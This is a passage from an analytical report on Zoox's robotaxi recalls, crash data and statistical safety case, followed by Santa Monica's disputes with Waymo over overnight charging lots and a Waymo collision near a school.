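The vehicle counts include every car that ran the faulty software, even if it never showed the fault. The first four recalls covered the test fleet as well as the robotaxis. The smoke recall covered only the robotaxis, so its lower count does not mean Zoox's fleet had shrunk. The smoke recall was Zoox's fifth in 16 months, though The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) called it the fourth in roughly 13 months.

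### Hard braking and a wrong prediction

Two crashes in April 2024 led to the first recall. In Las Vegas, a test car braked harder than necessary for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle moving between lanes of traffic came up fast behind another test car. The automated driving system (ADS) wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. Both cars had safety drivers. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), the cars could also brake unexpectedly when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk.

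NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Zoox told the agency that in its preliminary view neither problem was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the severity was low. It had updated both fleets by 7 November 2024 but did not file the recall until March 2025, "in light of NHTSA's position". NHTSA determined that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Three of the four caused injuries, which is a good reason to call the fault a defect even if Zoox was right that the situations were rare. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the agency closed the investigation in April 2025.

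That same month, a car in Las Vegas crept out of a driveway towards an empty robotaxi's lane and stopped. Zoox's software had predicted that the car would keep going and had planned the robotaxi's path accordingly. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car, without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox called the error an "inaccurately confident prediction". The software had given far too much weight to one of the other car's possible paths.

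Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the collision. Two days later, having confirmed in simulation that the fault appeared only above 40 mph, it let them return to slower roads. It finished updating the software a week after that.

### A fallen rider and 62 lane crossings

On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, who reported minor injuries from the first impact. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying in certain places beside the car when the car was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph).

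This was potentially the most dangerous of the five faults. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Zoox wrote that its cars have a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. In San Francisco the car moved after an impact, so that system evidently did not hold it in place. Zoox kept its driverless cars off the road for 13 days while it wrote and tested a fix.

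It took much longer to deal with the lane crossings. On 26 August 2025, a robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox looked for similar cases and had found 62 by 5 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). They had several causes:

- The software mislabelled double-parked vehicles.
- The car's route changed unexpectedly.
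- The car tried to avoid blocking a junction and did it badly.

An update on 7 November fixed some of these problems, and another on 19 December fixed more. Zoox reported no collisions from the crossings and did not mention pausing service. During those months, it opened rides to the public in Las Vegas and admitted its first invited riders in San Francisco. Zoox stopped its cars after collisions and near misses, but kept them running when harm was only possible. That priority is defensible, but oncoming drivers had to avoid stopped robotaxis for almost four months.

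### The Las Vegas fire and NHTSA's letter

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into a fire scene where crews were working. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A tactician, one of Zoox's remote assistants, guided it as it reversed out. The crews then set out cones that blocked two of the three lanes. Zoox reported no injuries.

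The faulty software version had been on the road since 23 April. Zoox told NHTSA that it had reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. It relied on stronger operating measures to keep its cars away from active fires until the new software was ready on 15 July.

On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) said that cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison noted that human drivers can be fined or jailed for obstructing emergency crews. He asked companies to fix the problem immediately and said NHTSA would schedule meetings with them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

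The letter names no company, and much of it may concern Waymo, which has far more cars. But Morrison wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", so a developer should expect its cars to meet them. That undercuts one defence Zoox could offer, that its own fleet has met only one. NHTSA added in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun drafting its first major safety guidance for the industry since 2017.

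Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before Morrison's letter, although Carrier Management reported that the recall followed the letter. Zoox submitted the first version of its filing to NHTSA on the day of the letter. The company had been discussing the incident with the agency since late June, so pressure from NHTSA may still have influenced the decision.

The size and number of recalls are a poor way to rank companies. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). That recall was large because Waymo's fleet is large. The number of recalls also depends on how closely a company monitors its cars and how readily it calls a fault a defect. The faults that lead to recalls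 are more informative. All five of Zoox's recalls concerned software, and none concerned the brakes, steering or doors that Zoox designed for the robotaxi.

### Reported crashes and injuries

NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, according to The Next Web. Most were probably minor. Since 2021, the agency's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, this included any physical contact, even a scrape.

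In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to separate serious crashes from trivial ones. They read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Of 53 crashes involving Zoox, they answered yes for five and maybe for another five. Together, those ten are 19% of Zoox's crashes, close to Waymo's 18% and well below Cruise's 35%.

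The 53 crashes show little about the robotaxi. All the crashes that the researchers could identify as driverless involved Waymo or Cruise, so Zoox's reports appear to come from its test fleet. The total of 123 also includes many test-fleet crashes. Dividing it by the robotaxis' nearly two million miles in March would give more than 60 crashes per million miles, but that rate would be meaningless because it leaves out the test fleet's much higher mileage.

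Individual reports give a better idea of what happens in a crash, although Zoox supplies the descriptions. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one from Austin in July 2026. A robotaxi carrying a passenger stopped for a pedestrian and a dog, and the car behind hit it. Zoox recorded no injury, though the passenger reported feeling dazed.

Several other reports from 2026 involve test cars:

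- In San Francisco in January, an SUV swerved out of a parking lane in front of a test car, which braked hard and tried to steer away. Platform Aeronaut lists a minor injury.
- In Santa Monica in February, an SUV hit the right rear corner of a test car that was preparing to change lanes. Platform Aeronaut again lists a minor injury.
- In San Francisco in the same month, a test car stopped abruptly after a left turn and the car behind hit it, without injuring anyone, according to Platform Aeronaut.
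- In Miami in March, the operator of a parked trailer swung its door into a test car's path. The door bounced back and struck the operator, whose injuries Platform Aeronaut lists as unknown.

In San Francisco on 17 January 2026, a robotaxi also hit the driver's door of a parked car as a man was opening it. The police were investigating the crash (O'Kane, 2026, *San Francisco Police Department investigating Zoox collision with a parked car*).

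Other drivers seem to have caused most of the crashes in this small selection. Across the industry, Teoh and colleagues also found that the automated vehicle was likely the main cause in only 14% of the crashes that might have merited a police report. But a car can contribute to being hit from behind, as the first recall showed. Sudden stops can also hurt people without a collision. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported that hard braking had injured test drivers at both companies.

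### How the safety case adds up the risks

In August 2026, the week it began charging fares, Zoox published the framework of its safety case. The framework adds up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and operations, which include the work of the tacticians. The sum is a predicted rate of harmful events at three levels of severity (collision, injury and death). Even minor injuries count, whether the injured person was in the robotaxi, in another vehicle or on foot.

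Zoox expresses each rate as miles per event, so a higher number is better. The rates have to be converted to events per mile before they can be added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software would cause an injury once every 2 million miles, vehicle faults once every 10 million, and operations once every 10 million. That is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 injuries per million miles, which add up to 0.7, or one injury about every 1.4 million miles.

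Now suppose an update halves the software risk to 0.25, but a new procedure for tacticians raises the operations risk to 0.5. The total becomes 0.85, so the service is more dangerous even though the car drives better. A company that tested only its software would miss the increase. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of the work, told Axios she believed no other company added up the risk from hardware, software and operations this way.

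Zoox compares the total with a benchmark for human drivers. It builds the benchmark from federal data on crashes, deaths and miles driven, split by road speed and weighted to match the roads in the robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD). A car that drives mostly on 25 mph streets should be compared with people driving on such streets, not with a national average that includes motorways and country roads.

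Zoox releases a change to safety-relevant software, hardware or procedures only after updating the safety case and checking that the combined estimate still meets its targets, a step it calls safety clearance. According to the text on CleanTechnica, Zoox accepts that an average rate is not enough, because a very rare situation barely changes the average even if the car handles it terribly. It therefore keeps a separate set of simulated near-crashes, many involving pedestrians and cyclists, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a normal human driver. For the electronics, it follows ISO 26262, an international standard that grades each hazard by how critical it is to safety.

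### What 3 million miles can prove

Zoox's robotaxis had driven a little over 3 million miles by August 2026. Hommes said this gave the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions.

If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile and the risk stays constant, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate, because any higher rate would have given that record less than a 5% chance.

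No Zoox robotaxi appears to have been in a fatal crash. With 3 million miles driven, the upper bound on Zoox's death rate is 3 divided by 3 million, or one death per million miles. More than 36,000 people die on American roads each year, according to a road safety official quoted in Smart Cities Dive, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, which works out to about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Zoox's record is thus compatible with a death rate about 90 times the national average, though nobody has reason to think the rate is that high.

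Zoox would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its death rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, or 250 million miles to show that it is below 1.2. Its robotaxis were covering about 8,000 miles a day, so 270 million miles would take more than 90 years. It would take about two years if Zoox deployed all 5,000 cars that its federal exemption allows and each drove as far per day as its current cars. Even Waymo, which had driven more than 220 million miles by August, had not driven that far.

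A single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles, because the upper bound for one event is about 4.7/*n*. Zoox also claims to be safer than human drivers. Showing that its death rate is half theirs would take 540 million miles without a death.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. Human drivers were in 1.49 injury crashes per million miles on city streets in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied.

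| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed without a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Death (national) | About 1.1 per 100 million miles | About 270 million |
| Injury crash (city streets) | 1.49 per million miles | About 2 million |
| Any crash reported to police (city streets) | 4.06 per million miles | About 740,000 |

Zoox has driven more than the 2 million miles in the second row, but not without an injury, since the scooter rider in San Francisco reported minor ones. If that was the only injury crash, Zoox's rate would be 0.33 per million miles, less than a quarter of the human rate of 1.49. The upper bound would be about 1.58, just above the human rate. Another few hundred thousand miles without an injury would bring the upper bound below the human rate, but a second injury crash would raise the total miles needed to about 4.2 million. Zoox has not published a count of injuries involving its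 robotaxis, so outsiders cannot complete the calculation.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to Zoox. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the true human rate is higher than 1.49, while Zoox has to report even minor injuries. But robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure.

The choice of benchmark also matters for deaths. On the city streets in the IIHS study, drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. To show that its rate is lower than 2.2, Zoox would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

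All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same, but it does not. Zoox's recall filings alone mention new software in July and November 2024; April, May, November and December 2025; and April and July 2026. Its 3 million miles were driven with many versions of the software, in different cities.

### Why Zoox relies on simulation, and how it could mislead

No company can drive 270 million miles before each software update, but simulation lets Zoox estimate the risk of a new version in advance. Simulation matters more to Zoox than to Waymo because Zoox's robotaxi cannot carry a safety driver.

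Zoox uses two main kinds of simulation. In the first, a program creates traffic situations and varies them to find the conditions in which the robotaxi is most likely to crash. Zoox then weights each result by how often its fleet meets such a situation on the road. In the second, Zoox replays the rarest and most dangerous moments from recordings of real drives through the new software. Zoox stages some scenes on closed courses, such as ones that are hard for the sensors to read, because simulation reproduces them poorly.

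The weighting turns simulated crashes into a real-world rate. Suppose the fleet meets a car creeping out of a driveway once every 1,000 miles, and the software hits it in one of every 10,000 simulations. This situation adds one collision per 10 million miles to the estimated rate. If drivers in a new city creep out of driveways five times as often, the true figure is one per 2 million miles, and Zoox will not know until it has driven there for some time.

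The predicted risk leaves out any dangerous situation that nobody has thought to simulate. The smoke in Las Vegas may be an example. Zoox was already using its safety clearance process in April 2025, so the process had presumably cleared the software that drove into the fire scene in 2026 and at least some of the software that made the needless lane crossings. This shows that the process can approve software with a fault serious enough for a recall. The predicted rate may still have been accurate, because a release can contain a rare fault and still cause fewer crashes overall than human drivers.

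The simulated people may also behave too predictably. In the 2025 collision in Las Vegas, the driving software assigned too much certainty to its prediction of what another driver would do. If the simulator is built on the same assumption about drivers, the robotaxi will pass simulated tests in situations it would handle badly on the road. Adding up the three kinds of risk can also give the wrong total, because some accidents happen only when failures combine, such as when a sensor misreads a scene and the planning software relies on that reading.

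Comparing predictions with actual driving is the best safeguard, and Hommes said Zoox does this regularly. Three million miles are enough to test the predicted rate of collisions, because human drivers would have had about 12 police-reported crashes over that distance. They are barely enough to test the rate of injuries, and far too few to test the rate of deaths. An accurate prediction for minor collisions gives only limited support to the rest of the model, because a scraped bumper at 5 mph and a fatal crash at 45 mph tend to have different causes.

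### The figures that Zoox has not published

Zoox chose the method for its framework, runs the simulations, sets the target and decides whether it has met that target. Axios pointed out that publishing such a document does not prove that a robotaxi is safe or replace independent certification.

The Next Web made a more practical criticism, noting that Zoox never defines how much safer "significantly safer" is or gives the rate its fleet currently achieves. Zoox describes its test in detail and says it has passed, but the target could be 10% below the human rate or 80% below.

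The public crash data cannot give a crash rate without mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) noted that Waymo is the only major operator to release its driverless miles voluntarily. Zoox gives rounded totals that are not broken down by city and do not match the crash reports.

Zoox published the framework two weeks after Peter Kurdock, the road safety campaigner, complained to Funk and O'Neil that promises were being made without data. Zoox says it measures its cars against real data on human drivers, checks its predictions against 3 million miles, and doesn't approve any release that misses the target. It has also promised to share its progress with regulators, riders and the public. The framework answers the complaint about method quite well, because an engineer can now dispute specific choices, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about missing data.

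Zoox could easily answer that too. The demonstration exemption required it to give NHTSA each vehicle's mileage, so it already has those figures. Publishing monthly miles, crashes and injuries for each city would let others check the claim, and Waymo's example suggests that a company can do this without harming its business.

### What the evidence about Waymo shows

In its public safety data, Waymo reports that its driverless cars have an injury crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers on ordinary streets, and a serious-injury crash rate 95% lower. It estimates that it avoided 841 injury crashes and 55 serious-injury crashes. That works out to about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, and about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The Verge (2026) gave a similar figure of 92% fewer serious-injury crashes for Waymo's first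 170 million miles.

The IIHS study is a partly independent check on Waymo's figures. Teoh and colleagues classified the crashes themselves and took the human rates from police and highway data, but they had to use Waymo's own mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, they found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Such similar results from two different methods make it unlikely that Waymo's advantage is an artefact of its own accounting.

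The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The study had too few cases to show whether Waymo does better with cyclists, and it provides almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo had none, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

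Waymo's results do not show that Zoox is safe. Teoh and colleagues warned that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to new places where Waymo operates. Zoox has different software, a different vehicle and about one seventieth of Waymo's mileage. The San Francisco result is a particular reason for caution, because Waymo had a much smaller advantage on the dense streets where Zoox also drives, despite having much more experience than Zoox. Waymo's record does show that a driverless car can be considerably safer than the average human driver, so Zoox's target is realistic.

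People also disagree about whether that is the right target. In Smart Cities Dive, Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association argued that the public should expect progress from driverless cars rather than perfection. But Teoh and colleagues wrote that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a service "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a careful person does better. A service with a good average can also have worrying individual cases, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is still examining a Waymo car's collision with a student in Santa Monica. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results showed that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data system was not good enough to monitor a large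 expansion continuously.

Crash rates also leave out the problem in Morrison's letter. The Verge noted that delays to emergency vehicles, such as when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, rarely appear in the data that Waymo must report to the federal government. Zoox's main measure counts harm only to people involved in a collision, so it would exclude harm to a patient whose ambulance was delayed by a robotaxi. Zoox says it tracks other operational measures as part of safety clearance, but it has not published a target for how often its cars may obstruct fire crews.

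## 2020 to 2026: Santa Monica's experience with delivery robots and Waymo

Santa Monica had six years of experience with driverless machines by the time Zoox's robotaxi arrived. The city had worked with several of the companies that tested there. It was also fighting Waymo in court over two charging lots, but that lawsuit concerns noise, light and traffic around the lots rather than how Waymo's cars drive.

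### Delivery robots, 2020 to 2022

Coco delivery robots, then run by Cyan Robotics, appeared on the city's pavements in August 2020. People steered them remotely. On 27 October the council passed an emergency one-year moratorium on fully autonomous delivery devices, as Hall recounted when Zoox launched. Coco's robots could continue operating because they were under human control.

Four months later, with the moratorium still in force, the city set up a trial Zero Emissions Delivery Zone with the Los Angeles Cleantech Incubator, which supports clean-technology companies. The zone covered one square mile, about an eighth of the city, and officials called it the first in the country. The partners included two makers of delivery robots, Coco and Kiwibot.

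The next trial took place on the road instead of the pavement. On 16 May 2022, the driverless-car company Motional began delivering food in Santa Monica for Uber Eats, with safety operators on board.

The council could ban one kind of delivery robot and invite another, but it had no such choice with robotaxis because California licenses them at the state level.

### Waymo's launch and the Teamsters protest

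Waymo launched its Los Angeles service on 11 October 2023 from a temporary stand on Third Street Promenade, a pedestrian shopping street in Santa Monica. About 30 members of Local 630 of the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, protested there. They objected on safety grounds, according to Newton's *Waymo Begins Offering Fully Autonomous Service in L.A. and Santa Monica*. The union's members also had an obvious interest in driving remaining a paid job.

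Other people in the area wanted to ride. By March 2024, when Waymo began driverless rides for selected members of the public, it had given more than 15,000 free early rides, and over 50,000 people had joined its waitlist. One early passenger, Juan Matute, wrote that the car obeyed the speed limit and detected more than most drivers did. He estimated that a quarter of the drivers he saw in Santa Monica were using their phones.

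The first driverless rides were free because Waymo was still waiting for the CPUC's permission to charge, which the agency granted that month. In November 2024, 13 months after the launch on the Promenade, Waymo opened the service to anyone with its app. The waitlist had reached about 300,000 people by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is getting ready to tackle Los Angeles' freeways*. Around 100 cars served 79 square miles, from Santa Monica and Marina del Rey to downtown Los Angeles.

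A year later, in November 2025, Waymo counted more than 50,000 rides that began or ended in Santa Monica, or nearly 1,700 a day.

### The charging lots on Broadway

In October 2023, Santa Monica issued permits for two charging lots at 1222 and 1310 Broadway, on land owned by SMF Property Holdings. Voltera Power, a charging company, runs the lots, and Waymo began using them in November 2024. In its legal complaint, described in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*, Waymo quotes the permits as covering a charging site for a ride-hailing company's "private fleet of autonomous vehicles". The permits stated that the site would operate 24 hours a day and that staff would clean the cars and do light maintenance.

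Apartment buildings stand close to both lots, and one lot is near an elementary school. Neighbours complained most often about the beeping of cars in reverse. They told the city that they woke to 12, 24, 40 or even 85 beeps in a row. They also described humming from the cars and chargers, clunks as cars drove over manhole covers, and workers talking loudly at night. A few said they had begun to hear phantom beeps.

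Floodlights and flashing headlights led residents to compare the street to a "mini-Las Vegas". City staff saw the blinking lights reflected on nearby buildings.

Traffic was the third problem. Up to 58 cars charged at each lot, and many reached them through 12th Court, a narrow alley. Some residents estimated that 200 driverless cars an hour went in and out. Late on 2 November 2025, dozens of Waymos filled the alley, and attendants took about 20 minutes to clear them. The city warned that such a queue could block an ambulance or fire engine.

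Some of the most specific evidence comes from sworn statements that the city filed in court, quoted in KABC's *City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations* (2026). One mother said the noise woke her five-year-old son two to four nights a week and that he had slept better before the nearby lot opened. The family had moved into the building only a few months before the lot opened, so her comparison covers a short earlier period.

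The number of people the lots disturbed is unclear. Waymo said in its complaint that the city's helpline had received more than 40 reports from at least 15 people since early 2025. Dozens signed petitions, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Santa Monica Orders Waymo to Halt Overnight Operations at Charging Facilities*.

Some residents put traffic cones in the alleys, which made the cars stop. Others stood in front of a car so that the ones behind it had to stop too, a tactic they called "stacking the Waymos". Both sides called the police at various times.

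Waymo made a number of changes:

- It told staff not to play music or talk loudly on the lots, and it banned vacuuming between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m.
- It planted bamboo and cypress around the edges to block light and absorb sound.
- It limited its cars to less than 10 mph in the alleys.
- After consulting federal regulators, it changed its software to cut the noise of the reversing beeps by more than 90%.
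- In December 2025 it released an update to switch off most lights during charging and to halve the number of long queues.

If the 90% figure refers to sound energy, the cut is 10 decibels, which most people hear as roughly half as loud. Even at half the loudness, a beep can still wake someone, especially if it repeats 40 times. Waymo could not turn the sound off, because federal rules require electric cars to make a warning sound when they reverse.

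### The council vote and the two lawsuits

On 18 November 2025, the council voted 6-0 to declare the overnight operations a public nuisance. The next day, the city ordered Waymo, Voltera and the landowner to stop all activity at the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. They did not confirm by the one-week deadline that they would comply.

After further talks failed, the city sent Waymo a list of ten demands on 10 December. It wanted Waymo to keep cars from queuing in the alleys, admit one vehicle at a time and turn off all external lights during charging. It also wanted Waymo to restrict overnight driving within half a mile of the lots, a considerable area in a city of eight square miles.

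Waymo sued the city on 17 December, and the city filed its own claim a week later. Waymo asked the court to declare that its overnight work was lawful and to stop the city from interfering. The city asked the court to declare the lots a nuisance and order them either closed overnight or made quieter.

Waymo's best argument is that the city had approved a 24-hour charging site for driverless cars, so it should have expected them to charge there at night. Waymo also pointed out that as recently as September 2025 the city had confirmed that cars could charge overnight and had written that noise complaints "have subsided". The city replied that no business may operate as a public nuisance. On this view, a permit does not excuse every effect the permitted activity has on the neighbours, and the city could not have known in 2023 how often the cars would beep.

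Waymo also relied on a California law, Government Code section 65850.7, that limits a city's power to restrict electric-vehicle charging. The law makes an exception for a "specific, adverse health or safety impact". Lost sleep might qualify, but the city would need to show that the lots caused it.

The two sides also disagreed about the noise. City staff had measured the sound at a Waymo lot and found that it did not break the noise ordinance, and Waymo said the city had never cited it for any violation. These facts only partly weaken the city's case, because nuisance law depends on whether an activity interferes with people's comfortable use of their homes. Repeated beeps at three in the morning can do that even if they stay within the ordinance's measurable limits.

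Waymo blamed some of the disturbance on residents. It attributed about 15% of the reported congestion incidents to one person who, it alleged, had blocked entrances, vandalised cars and harassed staff. The company counted 53 police reports. It later said people had honked horns at night and used smoke detectors to imitate the noise of its vehicles. Even if all of this is true, about 85% of the reported congestion incidents had other causes, by Waymo's own figure.

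In its statement to KABC, the company also accused the city of obstructing "properly permitted investment" during a fiscal crisis. It said the city's transport department had asked it to use the alley that officials were now complaining about.

A tenants' group, Santa Monicans for Renters' Rights, backed the city in February 2026, according to Fox LA's *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'*. In June the judge refused to let the lots' owner join the case as a defendant, according to *Judge Denies Santa Monica Landlord a Spot in Waymo Litigation* (2026).

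### The injunction of July 2026

The city did not want to wait for a trial, so it asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. The hearing was originally set for March. In April, Waymo's lawyers asked for more time to collect evidence, and the court moved the hearing to July, according to The Samohi, the student newspaper of Santa Monica High School.

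Judge Bradley S. Phillips of the Los Angeles County Superior Court granted the injunction on 27 July, barring Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. He had to consider how likely the city was to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime.

On the first point, Phillips found a reasonable probability that the city would prove a public nuisance. He accepted that the parties had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic, but the evidence did not show that their efforts had been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance", as *Waymo Appeals Overnight Recharging Ban in Santa Monica* (2026) quoted him. He evidently did not consider the permits or the state charging law a complete defence at this stage.

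On the second point, he found that the residents' loss of sleep outweighed the harm to Waymo, because the company could still offer rides at night with cars charged during the day.

Waymo answered that the order might limit its service during the most dangerous hours on the road, which it identified in its own research as midnight to 4 a.m. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* also cited a local figure that the company considered supportive, that about 22% of Los Angeles crashes that killed or seriously injured pedestrians happened between 9 p.m. and midnight. That period overlaps with the closure for only one hour, so the figure offers little support. The order did not prohibit rides, so the safety argument also depends on whether the closure would take many cars off the road at night.

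Mayor Caroline Torosis welcomed the ruling and said residents' sleep was "not negotiable". She also said driverless vehicles and their infrastructure had an important place in the city. The City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) stressed that the case had never been about whether the vehicles belonged there. The city had reason to take this position because it has no power to exclude them, but the position also fits its record since 2021 and the remedy it sought.

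### The appeal and where the case stands

Waymo filed a notice of appeal on 30 July and asked Phillips to suspend his order in the meantime. He refused on 7 August. According to *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026), he wrote that the request presented "no new facts" that changed his assessment and relied mainly on a marketing employee's statement that appeared to be hearsay.

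Four days later, Waymo asked California's Second District Court of Appeal for a writ of supersedeas, an order that pauses a lower court's ruling during an appeal. On 14 August, the appeal court suspended the injunction while it considered the request. The City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) pointed out that the court had not yet received the city's response. Waymo resumed using the lots around the clock, ending an overnight closure that had lasted less than three weeks.

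In September the court granted Waymo's petition and stayed the injunction until it decides the appeal. Hall (2026), in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, described the earlier ruling as overturned, but the order he quoted only suspends it. The brief passage he quoted gives no reasons, so it doesn't show whether the appeal judges agree with Phillips about the nuisance.

In late November 2026 the stay was still in place, and Waymo could operate the lots all night. Neither the appeal nor the trial appears to have produced a decision by early December. The overnight ban could return before the trial if Waymo loses the appeal, and the city can still ask for a permanent order at trial even if Waymo wins.

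Construction might settle part of the dispute sooner. Voltera wants to lower the kerb in more places so that cars can enter and leave without driving the length of the alley. The city had approved some of this work by July, and the trial court planned to review progress on 23 October. New entrances would move the queues and some of the noise away from the apartments along the alley, but would not reduce the voices or lights on the lots.

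### New zoning rules for depots

When Voltera applied for its permits, Santa Monica had no zoning rules written for driverless fleets. The council voted 7-0 to adopt emergency rules in July 2026, shortly before Phillips's decision. Santa Monica Next's *Council Briefs* reported that planning staff said they could not wait, because one company had already applied for a building permit and others had inquired.

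The rules confine new depots to certain commercial areas, including parts of Santa Monica, Lincoln and Olympic boulevards, and the area around the airport. Operators may not clean, maintain or service vehicles within 100 feet of a residential zone between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., but they may charge cars there overnight and drive them in and out to do so. An earlier draft would have effectively banned overnight charging, but staff changed it by the day of the meeting.

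The council therefore accepted overnight charging near homes at new sites while asking a court to stop overnight charging on Broadway. The city can argue that the Broadway lots are different because they have a history of complaints and a badly placed alley. But the new rules may not prevent the same trouble elsewhere, because they let cars arrive, reverse and leave at night, which caused much of the noise on Broadway.

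In September the council extended the rules for two more years (Alin, *Santa Monica Joins Westside Affordable Housing Trust*, 2026). In August, neighbouring Culver City's council debated a 45-day pause on building permits for driverless-fleet depots, because companies had asked about sites there and the city's code had no standards for such depots. The council did not approve the pause. Staff will instead look for ways to avoid the light and noise that Santa Monica experienced (City of Culver City, *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026*, 2026).

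### The collision near Grant Elementary School

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no human driver hit a nine-year-old child near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries.

Waymo said that the child suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. The company also cited a computer model in which an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a car at 14 mph would have struck with more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph.

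The comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph when the child appeared. But it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby, so a careful driver might already have slowed down. NHTSA opened an investigation into, among other things, whether the car had been cautious enough given how close it was to a school and to young pedestrians.

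The NTSB opened its own inquiry. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026, so the speeds and the comparison with a human driver come only from Waymo. Fast braking probably made the injuries less serious, but it is still unclear whether the car should have been going more slowly before it braked.

### Complaints about driving and complaints about depots

A new operator could face either kind of complaint, but different authorities would deal with them.

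| Complaint | Source of the problem | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a child near a school | Driving | NHTSA and the DMV |
| The Teamsters' safety objections | Driving | The DMV and the CPUC |
| Reversing beeps | Depot | NHTSA on the sound itself; the city or a court on where and when cars use a lot |
| Lights, voices, cleaning and charging hum | Depot | The city, through zoning or a nuisance claim |
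| Queues in the alley | Depot, though the cars wait on a public road | The operator, by sending fewer cars at once; the city, by approving new entrances |

Zoox's two-way car may beep less, because it can often leave a space without reversing. As an electric vehicle, it still has to make a warning sound at low speeds, and dozens of cars in one place could be audible at night. The two-way design doesn't affect noise from workers talking or light from the lot.

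Zoox could park more cars than Waymo did on Broadway. Zoox and the city are discussing 150 parking spaces, while the two Waymo lots held 116 cars at their busiest. However, Zoox would spread its cars over several sites, and parked cars make less noise than cars that come and go to charge.

The city can also write limits on hours, lighting and queues into the contract for its own car parks before the first car arrives, whereas on Broadway it has to persuade a court that a private site is a nuisance. But the parking income that Hall reported would give the city a financial reason to be more patient with Zoox's noise than it has been with Waymo's.

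## November 2026: the first rides in Santa Monica

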